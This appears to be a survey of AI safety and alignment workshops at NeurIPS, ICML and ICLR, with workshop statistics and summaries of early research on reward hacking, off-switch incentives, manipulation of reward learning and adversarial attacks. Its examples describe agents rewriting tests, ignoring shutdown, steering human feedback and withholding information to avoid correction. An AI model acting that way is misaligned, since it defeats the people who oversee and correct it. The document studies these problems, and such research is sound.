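# Safety and alignment workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2016 to 2026

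## How workshops at machine learning conferences work

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three largest academic conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. They stand for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations. ICLR usually meets in April or May, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December. Since 2016, researchers who worry that AI systems may cause serious harm have run one-day workshops at these conferences.

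Each conference lasts several days and includes several kinds of event. ICML 2025, for example, ran for a week in Vancouver with five invited talks, twelve tutorials, paper presentations and workshops, according to AIhub's *What's on the programme at #ICML2025?* (2025). The center of all three conferences is the main track, which consists of peer-reviewed papers that count as formal publications. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported 1,429 papers in the NeurIPS 2019 main track.

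A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject that volunteers propose and run as part of the conference. It usually follows the main track. ICLR described workshops in its call for 2026 as a place to discuss work in progress and future directions. The NeurIPS workshop chairs wrote in their 2018 FAQ that workshops should be "a cradle for emerging topics and people". They counted it a success when a series left to become its own conference, as the one on fairness, accountability and transparency had done.

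### From proposal to program

ICML's 2024 round is a convenient one to follow, because the conference published its criteria in full. ICML opened submissions on January 24 and closed them on February 15. A proposal ran to two pages, not counting CVs and references. Its authors had to describe the topics, explain why an ICML audience would care, draft a timetable, list the speakers and mark those who had confirmed. They also had to give the workshop's history and name similar events at ICML and NeurIPS in the previous year or two. ICML then judged the proposals on ten criteria:

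1. fit with ICML's papers and earlier workshops
2. potential impact
3. novelty, meaning an emerging topic
4. a good abstract and a clear purpose
5. the organizers' expertise in the subject
6. diversity among organizers and speakers
7. confirmed speakers who between them cover the topic
8. room for contributed work, such as posters and short talks
9. room for discussion
10. ways for people who cannot travel to take part

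Most of these criteria concern how well the workshop will run. Only the first three bear directly on the choice of subject, and they conflict with each other. A subject new to the conference is easier to defend as novel than as a good fit, and the reverse is true after five editions of a workshop on it. NeurIPS looked for much the same things. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues listed recurring faults in proposals: reliance on a series' past success, irrelevant or unconfirmed speakers, too little time for discussion, too broad a scope, and lip service to diversity.

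The way chairs choose among workshop proposals has varied considerably. In 2018, two members of a nine-person NeurIPS committee scored each proposal on nine dimensions. The chairs normalized each member's scores by that member's average, so that proposals assigned to a harsh grader were not at a disadvantage, and added the two results to rank the proposals. The committee then spent four hours in discussion, mostly on the middle of the ranking. Where several strong proposals covered one area, it accepted the strongest and encouraged that team to invite the others to join. In its 2019 guidance, NeurIPS told proposers that the chairs would decide by consensus and judgment rather than simply add up scores, and it kept this rule in its 2025 guidance.

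ICLR relied more on written reviews. Sui, Alquier and colleagues, in *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, reported 512 reviews from 96 reviewers for 122 proposals, or about four per proposal. Reviewers checked six hard requirements, including the handling of conflicts of interest and space for contributed work, and the chairs then weighed the top proposals on eight softer criteria. ICML 2026 used no outside reviewers. Neu and Paquette, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, wrote that they split the 247 proposals between them and cut them to about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, read them again and settled the final list over several video calls. They admitted that some choices came down to personal taste.

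Chairs try to balance the program across areas, so a crowded area loses more proposals than a quiet one. Salim, Han and colleagues turned down strong proposals on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) for this reason, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*. At ICML 2026, at least 60 proposals, roughly a quarter of the total, had some variant of "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in their titles, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful. The list of accepted workshops therefore understates a surge of interest in a subject, and it may overstate interest in a small subject that adds variety.

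### The organizers' call and the day itself

ICML told proposers on March 27, 2024, whether their workshops had been accepted, and required accepted workshops to notify authors by June 17. That left organizers 82 days to publish a call for papers, collect submissions, find reviewers and decide which papers to accept.

Organizers state what they want in a public call for papers, which is the best evidence of what a workshop was for. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), a NeurIPS meeting on explaining neural networks by analyzing their internal workings, invited papers of up to four or up to nine pages. Its organizers welcomed any submission that argued convincingly that it advanced the field, and asked in the same message for volunteers to review. Workshop reviewing is faster and lighter than main-track reviewing. At the NeurIPS 2021 DistShift workshop, authors submitted four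 pages by October 8 and received decisions on October 23, and reviewers were free to ignore the supplementary material. Fifteen days is enough to judge whether a paper is relevant and sensible, but not to check a long proof or rerun an experiment.

The conferences set some limits on how organizers run workshops. NeurIPS's 2023 guidance required workshops that took contributions to handle them through OpenReview or CMT, two online systems for submissions and reviews, and did not let them extend the deadline for notifying authors of decisions. Early notification matters because presenters from many countries need visas.

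Accepted authors mostly show posters, and a few give short talks between the invited ones. For 2018, NeurIPS recommended at most twelve talks a day and favored proposals that kept significant time for open or panel discussion. In its 2019 FAQ, NeurIPS required workshops to start no earlier than 8:00 a.m., end by 6:00 p.m., and include at least an hour and a half for lunch and two 45-minute breaks, which left at most seven hours of program. Presenters taped their posters to the walls because the conference provided no boards. NeurIPS offered to stream and record every workshop for free that year, whereas in 2018 organizers who wanted a video had to hire a local company. The record of what speakers said is therefore thinner for the early years. The conference gave each workshop four free registrations but no travel money, so organizers needed outside funding to fly speakers in.

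### What non-archival status means

Most workshops at these conferences are non-archival, meaning they publish no formal proceedings and authors may submit the same work elsewhere. The organizers of New In ML, a workshop for newcomers at ICML 2025, stated that it was non-archival and promised to accept every serious submission. The Women in Machine Learning (WiML) workshop at NeurIPS 2021 took one-page abstracts of new, already published and in-progress work.

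Under this arrangement, authors can present an unfinished result in December, hear objections from specialists, and submit an improved version to ICML a month or two later. They can also bring a paper published in another field's journal to an audience that would not otherwise have read it. For a young subject, this second use may matter as much as the first.

The main drawback of a workshop paper is that academic hiring and grant committees give it much less weight than a main-track paper, so a student who writes only for workshops is taking a career risk. Acceptance is also weak evidence that a result is correct, because the review is light. Non-archival papers can still be public, though. ICLR requires organizers of its 2027 workshops to put all accepted papers on OpenReview by the notification deadline. The same study can be a workshop poster one year and a main-track paper the next,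 so adding workshop and main-track totals together counts some work twice.

### Proposals and acceptances, 2018 to 2026

Judging whether safety workshops became more common requires knowing how many workshops there were in total. These figures come mainly from the chairs' announcements. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues) and *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, 2022) cover the first meetings that mixed in-person and virtual workshops. The NeurIPS announcement for 2026 covers three host cities.

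The rows for 2019 and 2020 are less certain because their figures come from trade sites. Packt Hub, the source for 2019, also gave 140 proposals for 2018, when that year's chairs reported 114. TOPBOTS is the source for the 160 proposals in 2020. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops*, Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues reported 131 proposals and called that "roughly on par with last year", although 131 is 18% lower than 160. The 2020 total may have been lower than 160, or the chairs may have been speaking loosely.

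| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 114 | 39 | 34.2% | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 111 | 51 | 45.9% | Packt Hub |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 160 | 60 | 37.5% | TOPBOTS |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 131 | 60 | 45.8% | Goldenberg and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59.4% | Sedghi and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 34.7% | Lin and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27.5% | Salim and colleagues |
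| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21.4% | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51.0% | Walcott-Bryant and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19.4% | Sui and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 32.8% | Sui and colleagues |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 17.8% | Neu and Paquette |

NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, judged 454 valid, and accepted 22.5% of those. The chairs called the total a significant increase over 2025 but did not give the 2025 number. Neu and Paquette put ICML's 2025 total at about 150, so proposals there rose by about 65% in a year. They announced 44 workshops, but their post lists 43.

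The number of workshop proposals at NeurIPS more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2026, but the number accepted stayed between 56 and 63 from 2020 to 2024 and jumped only after that. Much of this is due to how many rooms were available. NeurIPS 2026 is spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and ICLR doubled its workshop program in 2025 by holding workshops on two days.

The same increase in safety workshops therefore means different things in different years. Any increase at NeurIPS between 2020 and 2024 took places that would have gone to other subjects. After 2024 the whole program grew by 82%, so safety workshops had to grow by as much to keep their share. Going from three of 56 workshops in 2024 to five of 102 in 2026, for example, would be a slight decline in share. The acceptance rate also fell, so a workshop accepted in 2026 had beaten far more competitors than one accepted in 2022.

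### Which workshops count as safety workshops

This report counts a workshop if its call names safety, alignment, or the prevention of harm from failure or misuse as its purpose. The title alone is not enough. For example, ICLR 2025 hosted a workshop on representational alignment, which is the degree to which two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, represent things in similar ways. This is a different subject from alignment as defined below. Including a safety paper is not enough either, because almost any workshop on optimization or robotics might then qualify. The rule leaves out useful technical work that its authors did not describe as safety research. The count also excludes SafeAI and AISafety, parallel series hosted by the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI.

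A few terms recur in nearly every call.

- *Alignment* is making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An aligned assistant that summarizes a contract reports the clause its user will dislike.
- *Robustness* is keeping acceptable behavior under unusual or hostile inputs. A robust driving system still stops for a pedestrian in heavy snow.
- *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A model that learned from one hospital's X-rays may fail on images from another hospital's scanner.
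- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit.
- *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the objective was meant to capture. A coding system that earns reward for passing tests may rewrite the tests.
- *Near-term safety* deals with failures of present systems, such as a self-driving car that does not see a cyclist.
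- *Long-term safety* deals with risks from much more capable systems, such as one that resists its operators' attempts to switch it off.

Workshop organizers have divided safety into near-term and long-term problems, but not all in the same way. Robustness belongs to both categories. Misreading a stop sign is a present problem, but a system that behaves well only on familiar inputs also becomes more dangerous as people trust it with more.

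## 2016 and 2017: from reliable machine learning to aligned AI

The earliest workshops in this history were about reliability. Three were titled Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and took place at ICML in New York on June 23, 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona on December 9, 2016, and at ICML in Sydney on August 11, 2017. Some of the same organizers held a fourth workshop, Aligned Artificial Intelligence, at NIPS on December 9, 2017. Each of the four was a small part of a large program. The 2016 NIPS workshop book (NIPS, 2016) lists 50 workshops, 28 of them on the same day as the one on reliability.

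### The organizers

ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists six organizers for the first workshop. Two of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from AI systems far more capable than today's. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, Smitha Milli and Adrian Weller signed the third call by first name (Weller, 2017, *CfP*), and ICML's program (2017) lists the same four people.

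| Organizer | Affiliation | ICML 2016 | NIPS 2016 | ICML 2017 | Aligned AI 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | yes | yes | yes | |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | yes | yes | | |
| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State | yes | | | |
| Andrew Critch | MIRI | yes | | | |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI | yes | | | |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | | yes | yes | yes |
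| David Duvenaud | Toronto | | yes | | yes |
| Smitha Milli | Berkeley | | | yes | |
| David Krueger | not listed | | | | yes |
| Anca Dragan | not listed | | | | yes |

The affiliations come from the two 2016 calls and, for Milli, from her 2017 email address. The NIPS program for Aligned AI listed only names.

### How the calls changed

Steinhardt (2016) asked in *CfP*, a message of April 5, how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well so far will keep working when its inputs are new or chosen by an opponent. He wanted approaches that were principled or came with performance guarantees, and he grouped the questions under robustness, adaptation and monitoring.

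Robustness covered hostile and unfamiliar inputs, as well as the less obvious problem of training data that depends on the system's earlier behavior. For example, once a spam filter is in use, spammers rewrite their messages to get past it, so the filter partly shapes the data it is later trained on.

Under adaptation, Steinhardt asked how a system can detect and cope with large changes in its surroundings, including the extreme case where training and test inputs don't overlap at all. The usual statistical remedy, reweighting the training data, fails in that case. Suppose night scenes make up 10% of a driving system's training images but 50% of what it meets on the road. Engineers can make the training set match the road by counting each night image five times as heavily (0.5 / 0.1) and each day image a little over half as heavily (0.5 / 0.9). This doesn't work if the training set has no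 night images, because there are none to count more heavily.

Monitoring concerned how people can judge for themselves whether a large system still performs well, and how they can step in when it does not. Scale makes this hard. If a system makes a serious error in one out of 100,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 500 decisions, the reviewer has about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one such error.

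Steinhardt (2016) listed five headings in a second *CfP*, for the Barcelona workshop. One of the new headings, awareness, was only partly new in content. It included the question of how a system can recognize strange inputs and act conservatively, which had been under robustness in April. It also included calibration. A model is poorly calibrated if, for example, only 60% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right.

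The other addition, value learning, was a bigger change of subject. Steinhardt asked how a system with many competing requirements could learn a function that balances them, how it should act while unsure of that function, and whether it would reflect the values of its users. A self-driving car, for example, has to balance speed, comfort and risk to pedestrians. Nobody can specify exactly how much each should count, so engineers may try to infer this from what people do or approve of. The April call had touched on the idea in one question about adaptation, which ended with a clause on acting under uncertainty about the loss function (the formula that scores a system's errors). By September, a whole heading had replaced that clause. Hadfield-Menell, who worked on this problem, had joined the organizers in between, which may explain the change.

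By July 2017 the list had grown to seven topics. Weller and his co-organizers renamed value learning "value alignment" but kept its three questions word for word. They also added reward hacking and human factors. Human factors covered people who adapt to a system, make mistakes with it or try to defeat it, such as drivers who learn that an autonomous car always yields and start cutting in front of it.

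The public abstracts were narrower than the calls. The one NIPS printed listed four aspects and left out value learning, and the one in the ICML program listed three, all about reliability. The organizers may have written these texts earlier, for their proposals, or they may have chosen to lead with topics most attendees would recognize. Those topics did interest some readers. A French researcher who forwarded the 2017 call to a mailing list for specialists in imprecise probability recommended the robustness aspects in particular.

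With the fourth workshop the order turned around. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, started from the claim that a useful autonomous agent must share the objectives of the people it affects. They then named three challenges:

- learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, for example from demonstrations or feedback
- engineering reliable systems, which took in distribution shift, adversarial data and learners that admit when they do not know an answer
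- coping with limited rationality and incomplete information, in the machine and in its users

The second of these challenges covers nearly everything in the first call. Reliability was the whole subject in April 2016, but twenty months later it was one means of getting a system to do what people want. The third challenge was newer. A person who tells a household robot to "clean the kitchen" has given it an incomplete instruction, and may also point at the wrong cupboard. A system that treats every human signal as correct will learn the mistakes too.

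### June 2016: a paper and a colloquium

In June 2016, the same month as the first workshop, Steinhardt and five researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They defined an accident as a case in which designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

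The designers may choose the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect), and one that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). The designers may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. A cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The paper's term for this problem was scalable oversight. Even with the right objective, the learning process may do damage. A robot that tries out mopping strategies should never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and strategies that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distribution shift).

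To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and its initial state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened had the robot done nothing filters out changes it did not cause. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box will drop it. They also considered penalizing influence, measured by how precisely an agent's actions determine its future state. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

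Steinhardt sent out the first call in April 2016, two months before the paper appeared, so it cannot have been a response to the paper. Distribution shift is prominent in both, and monitoring in the call overlaps somewhat with scalable oversight in the paper. The call did not include reward hacking or side effects. Reward hacking became a heading in July 2017. Side effects never did, although Satinder Singh gave a talk about them at Aligned AI. Amodei and colleagues thought that scenarios about superintelligent machines were unnecessary and tended to produce imprecise speculation, and the calls similarly kept to self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

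MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran the other event, the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, in Berkeley from May 27 to June 17, 2016. By MIRI's account, it ended the day before ICML. It spent about a week each on transparency, robustness, preference specification, and situations with several agents. Jim Babcock discussed how to test a very capable system that might tamper with its test environment. Tom Everitt proposed a way to keep agents from seizing control of their own reward signal. Andrew Critch presented a theorem about programs that come to cooperate by reading each other's source code.

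Critch, Dietterich and Taylor, half of the organizers of the ICML workshop, spoke at the colloquium, where Taylor presented a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems. The written agenda, Taylor (2016), discusses how hard it is to state a goal such as curing Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", because attempts to formalize it usually reward something nobody wanted. The colloquium in Berkeley gave human preferences their own week in June, but the ICML workshop, held in New York six days after the colloquium closed, had no heading for the subject. The organizers had brought to ICML the part of their agenda that machine learning researchers already considered machine learning.

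### What people presented in Barcelona

The NIPS 2016 program is the best record of what a Reliable Machine Learning workshop covered, since ICML printed no list of talks for the 2017 one. Much of the day concerned engineering practice, with talks on rules for reliable machine learning, a scoring scheme for systems in production, a debugger for machine learning code and a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial examples. Anca Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives" was the only talk whose title referred to the objectives a system should have.

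Yishay Mansour's talk fits especially well with the first call's emphasis on guarantees. He modeled prediction from corrupted data as a game between an adversary, who picks one of a finite set of rules for altering the input, and a predictor, who tries to recover the truth. Mansour and his co-authors found efficient algorithms that come close to the best possible strategy, both when the adversary commits to a rule in advance and when the adversary sees the clean input first. The algorithms assume a known, finite list of alterations, which real attackers have no reason to stick to.

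CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and a co-sponsor of the workshop, counted 29 papers and described them all as AI safety papers. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, picked out papers of long-term relevance from the whole conference in Krakovna (2016), *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*. Only three came from this workshop. She did not claim that her list was complete, but it suggests that most of the workshop's papers were about more immediate failures rather than long-term safety.

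Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike wrote one of the three. They studied an agent that learns what its reward is while already trying to maximize it. Such an agent has a reason to interfere with its own learning. For example, a household robot might think its owner is equally likely to want the floor swept or the garage sorted. It would earn 10 for sweeping, which it does well, and 2 for sorting. Its expected reward is 6 if it asks honestly, but 10 if it can phrase the question so that the owner always answers "the floor". Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive.

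Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell examined robots with off switches, starting from a game that Hadfield-Menell had presented at the MIRI colloquium. In the game, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. If a planned action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, the expected value of acting immediately is 0. If the robot instead waits and lets a person with perfect judgment switch it off in the bad case, the expected value is 5, so the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

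The argument weakens when people make mistakes. If a robot is certain its action is worth +10, and a person wrongly stops it a quarter of the time, it gets 10 by ignoring the switch and 7.5 on average by respecting it. That loss of 2.5 may well be worth accepting if the robot's certainty is sometimes misplaced. Hadfield-Menell showed that without uncertainty about human preferences, even slightly imperfect human judgment leaves the robot either useless or unwilling to be stopped. The workshop poster examined the opposite remedy, rewarding the robot for compliance, and its bad side effects.

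The remaining paper, by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, addressed forgetting in game-playing systems that learn from a record of recent experience. As these systems improve, they stop crashing and crashes disappear from the record, so they gradually forget how to avoid them and crash again. Lipton and colleagues added a second model, which they called intrinsic fear, to estimate how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. The method still needs some catastrophes to learn from, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less acceptable on a road.

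Krakovna noticed that most of the safety papers at the conference dealt with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In the inverse version, it infers from someone's behavior what reward they are pursuing. She thought the approach was promising and hoped for more variety the next year.

### Adversarial examples for a learned reward

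The 2017 Aligned AI program was largely about this problem of conveying human wishes to a machine. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback, Jan Leike on learning reward functions, and Owain Evans on predicting what people would conclude after careful thought. Goodfellow, who also spoke at that year's Machine Learning and Computer Security workshop, raised an objection to much of this work.

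In the slides for *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, Goodfellow (2017) argues that guaranteeing safety through alignment probably requires solving adversarial robustness first. He reasons that if alignment means learning and respecting human preferences, then people have worked on it for decades, because an image classifier is a model of how people prefer to label images. Such classifiers are accurate on ordinary pictures but fail badly on adversarial ones. A reward model trained on human judgments is also a model of human preferences. An agent that maximizes the learned reward searches for the input that scores highest, as an attacker would, so it can end up at the model's worst errors even if nobody intends harm.

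An example with invented numbers shows the effect. An agent has ten possible actions. The second column shows how much people would value each one, but the agent has access only to the learned estimate.

| Action | True reward | Learned estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
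| 8 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | +7 |

Both columns have a mean of 5, so the estimates are right on average, and the model is off by at most 1 on nine of the ten actions. Yet the agent picks action 10, expecting 9, and gets 2, the worst outcome available. A random choice would have given 5 on average. Accuracy on average doesn't limit how far the agent can fall below the best action, but a limit on every error does. If the model were off by at most 1 on every action, the agent could end up at most 2 below the best action, because the model could overrate the chosen action by 1 and underrate the best one by 1.

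The problem gets worse when the agent has more actions to choose from. If each action has a 1% chance of being overrated by enough that the agent chooses it, the chance that this happens to at least one of ten actions is about 10%. With a thousand actions, it is nearly 100%. A more capable agent can think of more actions, so it is more likely to find one that the same reward model overrates.

An obvious fix is to have the agent avoid actions when the model's confidence is low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed something similar, which they called inverse reward design, in another paper at the same conference. Their agent treats the reward its designers wrote only as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. If it encounters lava, which was absent from the training environment, it allows for the possibility that the designers hate lava and keeps away. Goodfellow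 replied to proposals of this kind that models often assign much higher confidence to adversarial examples than to natural inputs they classify correctly. In the table, caution helps if the model's confidence in action 10 is 60%, but not if it is 99%.

He also considered agents that imitate things people have liked instead of maximizing a score. This is easier, but such agents can learn the wrong things from their examples. He described a system for generating cat pictures that had learned from its training data to include symbols floating around the cats.

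A good reply to Goodfellow is that people can keep giving feedback. After the agent tries action 10 once, they rate it 2, the estimate drops, and the agent switches to action 5, the best one. On this view, a fragile reward model is tolerable, though it requires extra ratings and leads to some bad episodes. The reply works for a robot learning a backflip in simulation, but not where a single bad episode cannot be undone or where the raters can also be fooled.

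Goodfellow did not think alignment was the only route to safety or necessarily the best one, because people manage to cooperate even though their values differ and some have bad values. He described two recent defenses for image classifiers and said there was still a long way to go. He also said that the standard research problem, resisting tiny changes to an image, was the wrong one for alignment, and that researchers should instead study the inputs a reward-maximizing agent would actually reach. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raised a similar worry. It reviewed a range of popular alignment agendas and, on what it called a subjective rating, found in each some risk that the main system would exploit the model meant to align it.

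### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, spoke directly after Goodfellow and compared the designer of a reward function to someone writing a contract. The written version of her argument, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), came out four months later. It begins with the economist's ideal, a contract that specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the worker's interests perfectly with the employer's, but nobody can write one.

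Their example is a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order leaves out exceptions that the parties intend. They do not intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game with the game's points as reward, and the agent found it could score well by circling around a few targets without finishing the race.

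Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took economists' explanations for why contracts stay incomplete and looked for the counterpart of each in AI. People drafting contracts can't foresee every circumstance, and neither can AI designers, which leads to side effects. Drafting costs money, and so does engineering. Contracts leave out things that matter to both parties but that no court could verify, much as reward functions leave out goals that no known learning method can put into a reward. Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, just as a designer may release a system and plan to revise its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that wrong reward functions are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, so designers should aim to design well on the assumption that the reward will be wrong.

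The paper's main contribution was to explain why human contracts still work most of the time. Courts, customs and shared expectations supply the missing terms, so the farmer knows without being told that rotten peas are unacceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on machines that could fill the gaps in their instructions from the same sources.

They acknowledged an obvious weakness in the comparison. A worker has interests of his own, whereas an AI system has only the goal its designers gave it, so there seems to be nobody to bargain with. They answered that a conflict arises as soon as the written reward differs from what people want, because the system then acts on the reward while people act on what they want, and each may do well at the other's expense. They called such systems "weakly strategic" and reserved "strongly strategic" for systems that might manipulate people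 or rewrite their own rewards. Planned revision is no longer safe with a strongly strategic system, because it may withhold information to prevent a change to its reward that it foresees.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), Krakovna named this talk and Goodfellow's as her favorites of the workshop. But she thought specifying an objective was even harder than writing a contract, because the people who draft a contract share some common sense that artificial agents lacked. This is a fair objection to borrowing solutions from contract law, but a weaker one to the research proposal, which was about how to give machines that shared background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield published the paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2019, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) still cites it.

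### "Slowly going mainstream"

In the same report, Krakovna wrote that near-term safety was now mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". There was some evidence for this at NIPS, which had accepted a workshop with alignment in its title and scheduled talks on several papers about long-term problems. Krakovna described the workshop as a more long-term version of the reliability workshops. One of the papers, by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues, dealt with groups of machines that people need to be able to interrupt. If one self-driving car often stops because its passenger intervenes, the car behind it may learn to prevent those interventions, even if neither car would learn to avoid being stopped itself. Pieter Abbeel ended his keynote by asking how to make sure that machines smarter than people would care about what people care about.

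But her judgment was one attendee's impression, and she had worked for years to bring this about. She discussed four papers on value alignment from a main track of several hundred. The new workshop's poster session had twelve presenters, while the reliability workshop had 29 papers a year earlier. These numbers count different things, but they are little evidence of rapid growth in interest. Three of the five organizers of Aligned AI had also organized the Barcelona workshop, and a fourth, Dragan, had spoken there.

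It is also unclear what was becoming mainstream, because a method can spread through a field much faster than the worry that led someone to invent it. Christiano and colleagues had shown that a person can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task few people could demonstrate, by repeatedly picking the better of two short clips. This is useful to anyone who wants more capable robots, whatever they think about the long term. Goodfellow made a similar point in his talk, observing that human input can make reinforcement learning systems more capable. His example was the Go program AlphaGo, which had started from records of human games.

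The division between the two groups of researchers outlasted 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), one of the main goals of a safety workshop held that year was still to bring the near-term and long-term communities together.

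## 2017 to 2021: safety inside workshops on security, robustness and trust

On December 8, 2017, the day before Aligned Artificial Intelligence, Steinhardt and five other researchers ran another workshop at NIPS, Machine Learning and Computer Security. Over the next few years, safety topics often appeared at the three conferences in workshops on security, robustness or trust. One workshop, Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019, was meant to cover the whole subject of safety, and one of its organizers published a breakdown of the accepted papers.

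| Workshop | Conference | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning and Computer Security | NIPS 2017 | Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang, Dawn Song |
| Security in Machine Learning | NeurIPS 2018 | Nicolas Papernot, Florian Tramèr, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Matt Fredrikson, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Safe Machine Learning | ICLR 2019 | Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Andrew Trask, Jonathan Uesato, Christina Heinze-Deml, Ray Jiang, Adrian Weller |
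| Towards Trustworthy ML | ICLR 2020 | Nicolas Papernot, Florian Tramèr, Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini, Shibani Santurkar |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | ICLR 2021 | Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein, Dawn Song |

Papernot worked on three of these workshops, and Steinhardt, Tramèr, Li and Song on two each. Safe Machine Learning shared no organizers with the other four, although Steinhardt and Carlini reviewed papers for it (ICLR, 2019).

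### Security workshops in 2017 and 2018

Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues, in *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, gave three reasons why learning systems still lacked a science of security. First, people can attack these systems in very different ways. Second, it is hard to identify where an attacker can get in, because the data's origins are hard to trace. For example, a program that predicts stock prices from public comments takes in text from many strangers, any of whom may be trying to move the price. Third, the field had no formal definitions of security that suited learning systems.

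Liu and Steinhardt chaired the program committee. In their *Call for Papers* (2017), they asked for work on poisoned training data, adversarial examples, model theft and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property). They also asked for strategic analyses of present and future misuse, which they promised to judge on clarity and the importance of the question. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, gave a talk on international security. *BadNets*, on weaknesses in the supply chain for trained models, won the prize for the best paper on attacks.

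Security research is useful for safety because it deals with the worst case, and an agent that maximizes a faulty reward may end up there, as Goodfellow argued the next day at Aligned AI. But security researchers normally start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they can do. An agent that finds a loophole in its reward involves no attacker, and nobody can list its options in advance. A proof that a classifier withstands anyone who alters 1% of an image is therefore little help in predicting what such an agent will find. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, nevertheless supported the 2017 workshop under its program on risks from advanced AI.

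Papernot chaired the follow-up workshop in Montreal, for which NeurIPS (2018) lists 27 new papers and three that had already appeared elsewhere. Most of them were about attacks on models or defenses against attacks. Uesato and three colleagues applied the same approach to agents, searching for situations in which a trained agent fails catastrophically instead of waiting for random tests to find one. Five months later, Uesato helped organize the Safe Machine Learning workshop.

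### Specification, robustness and assurance

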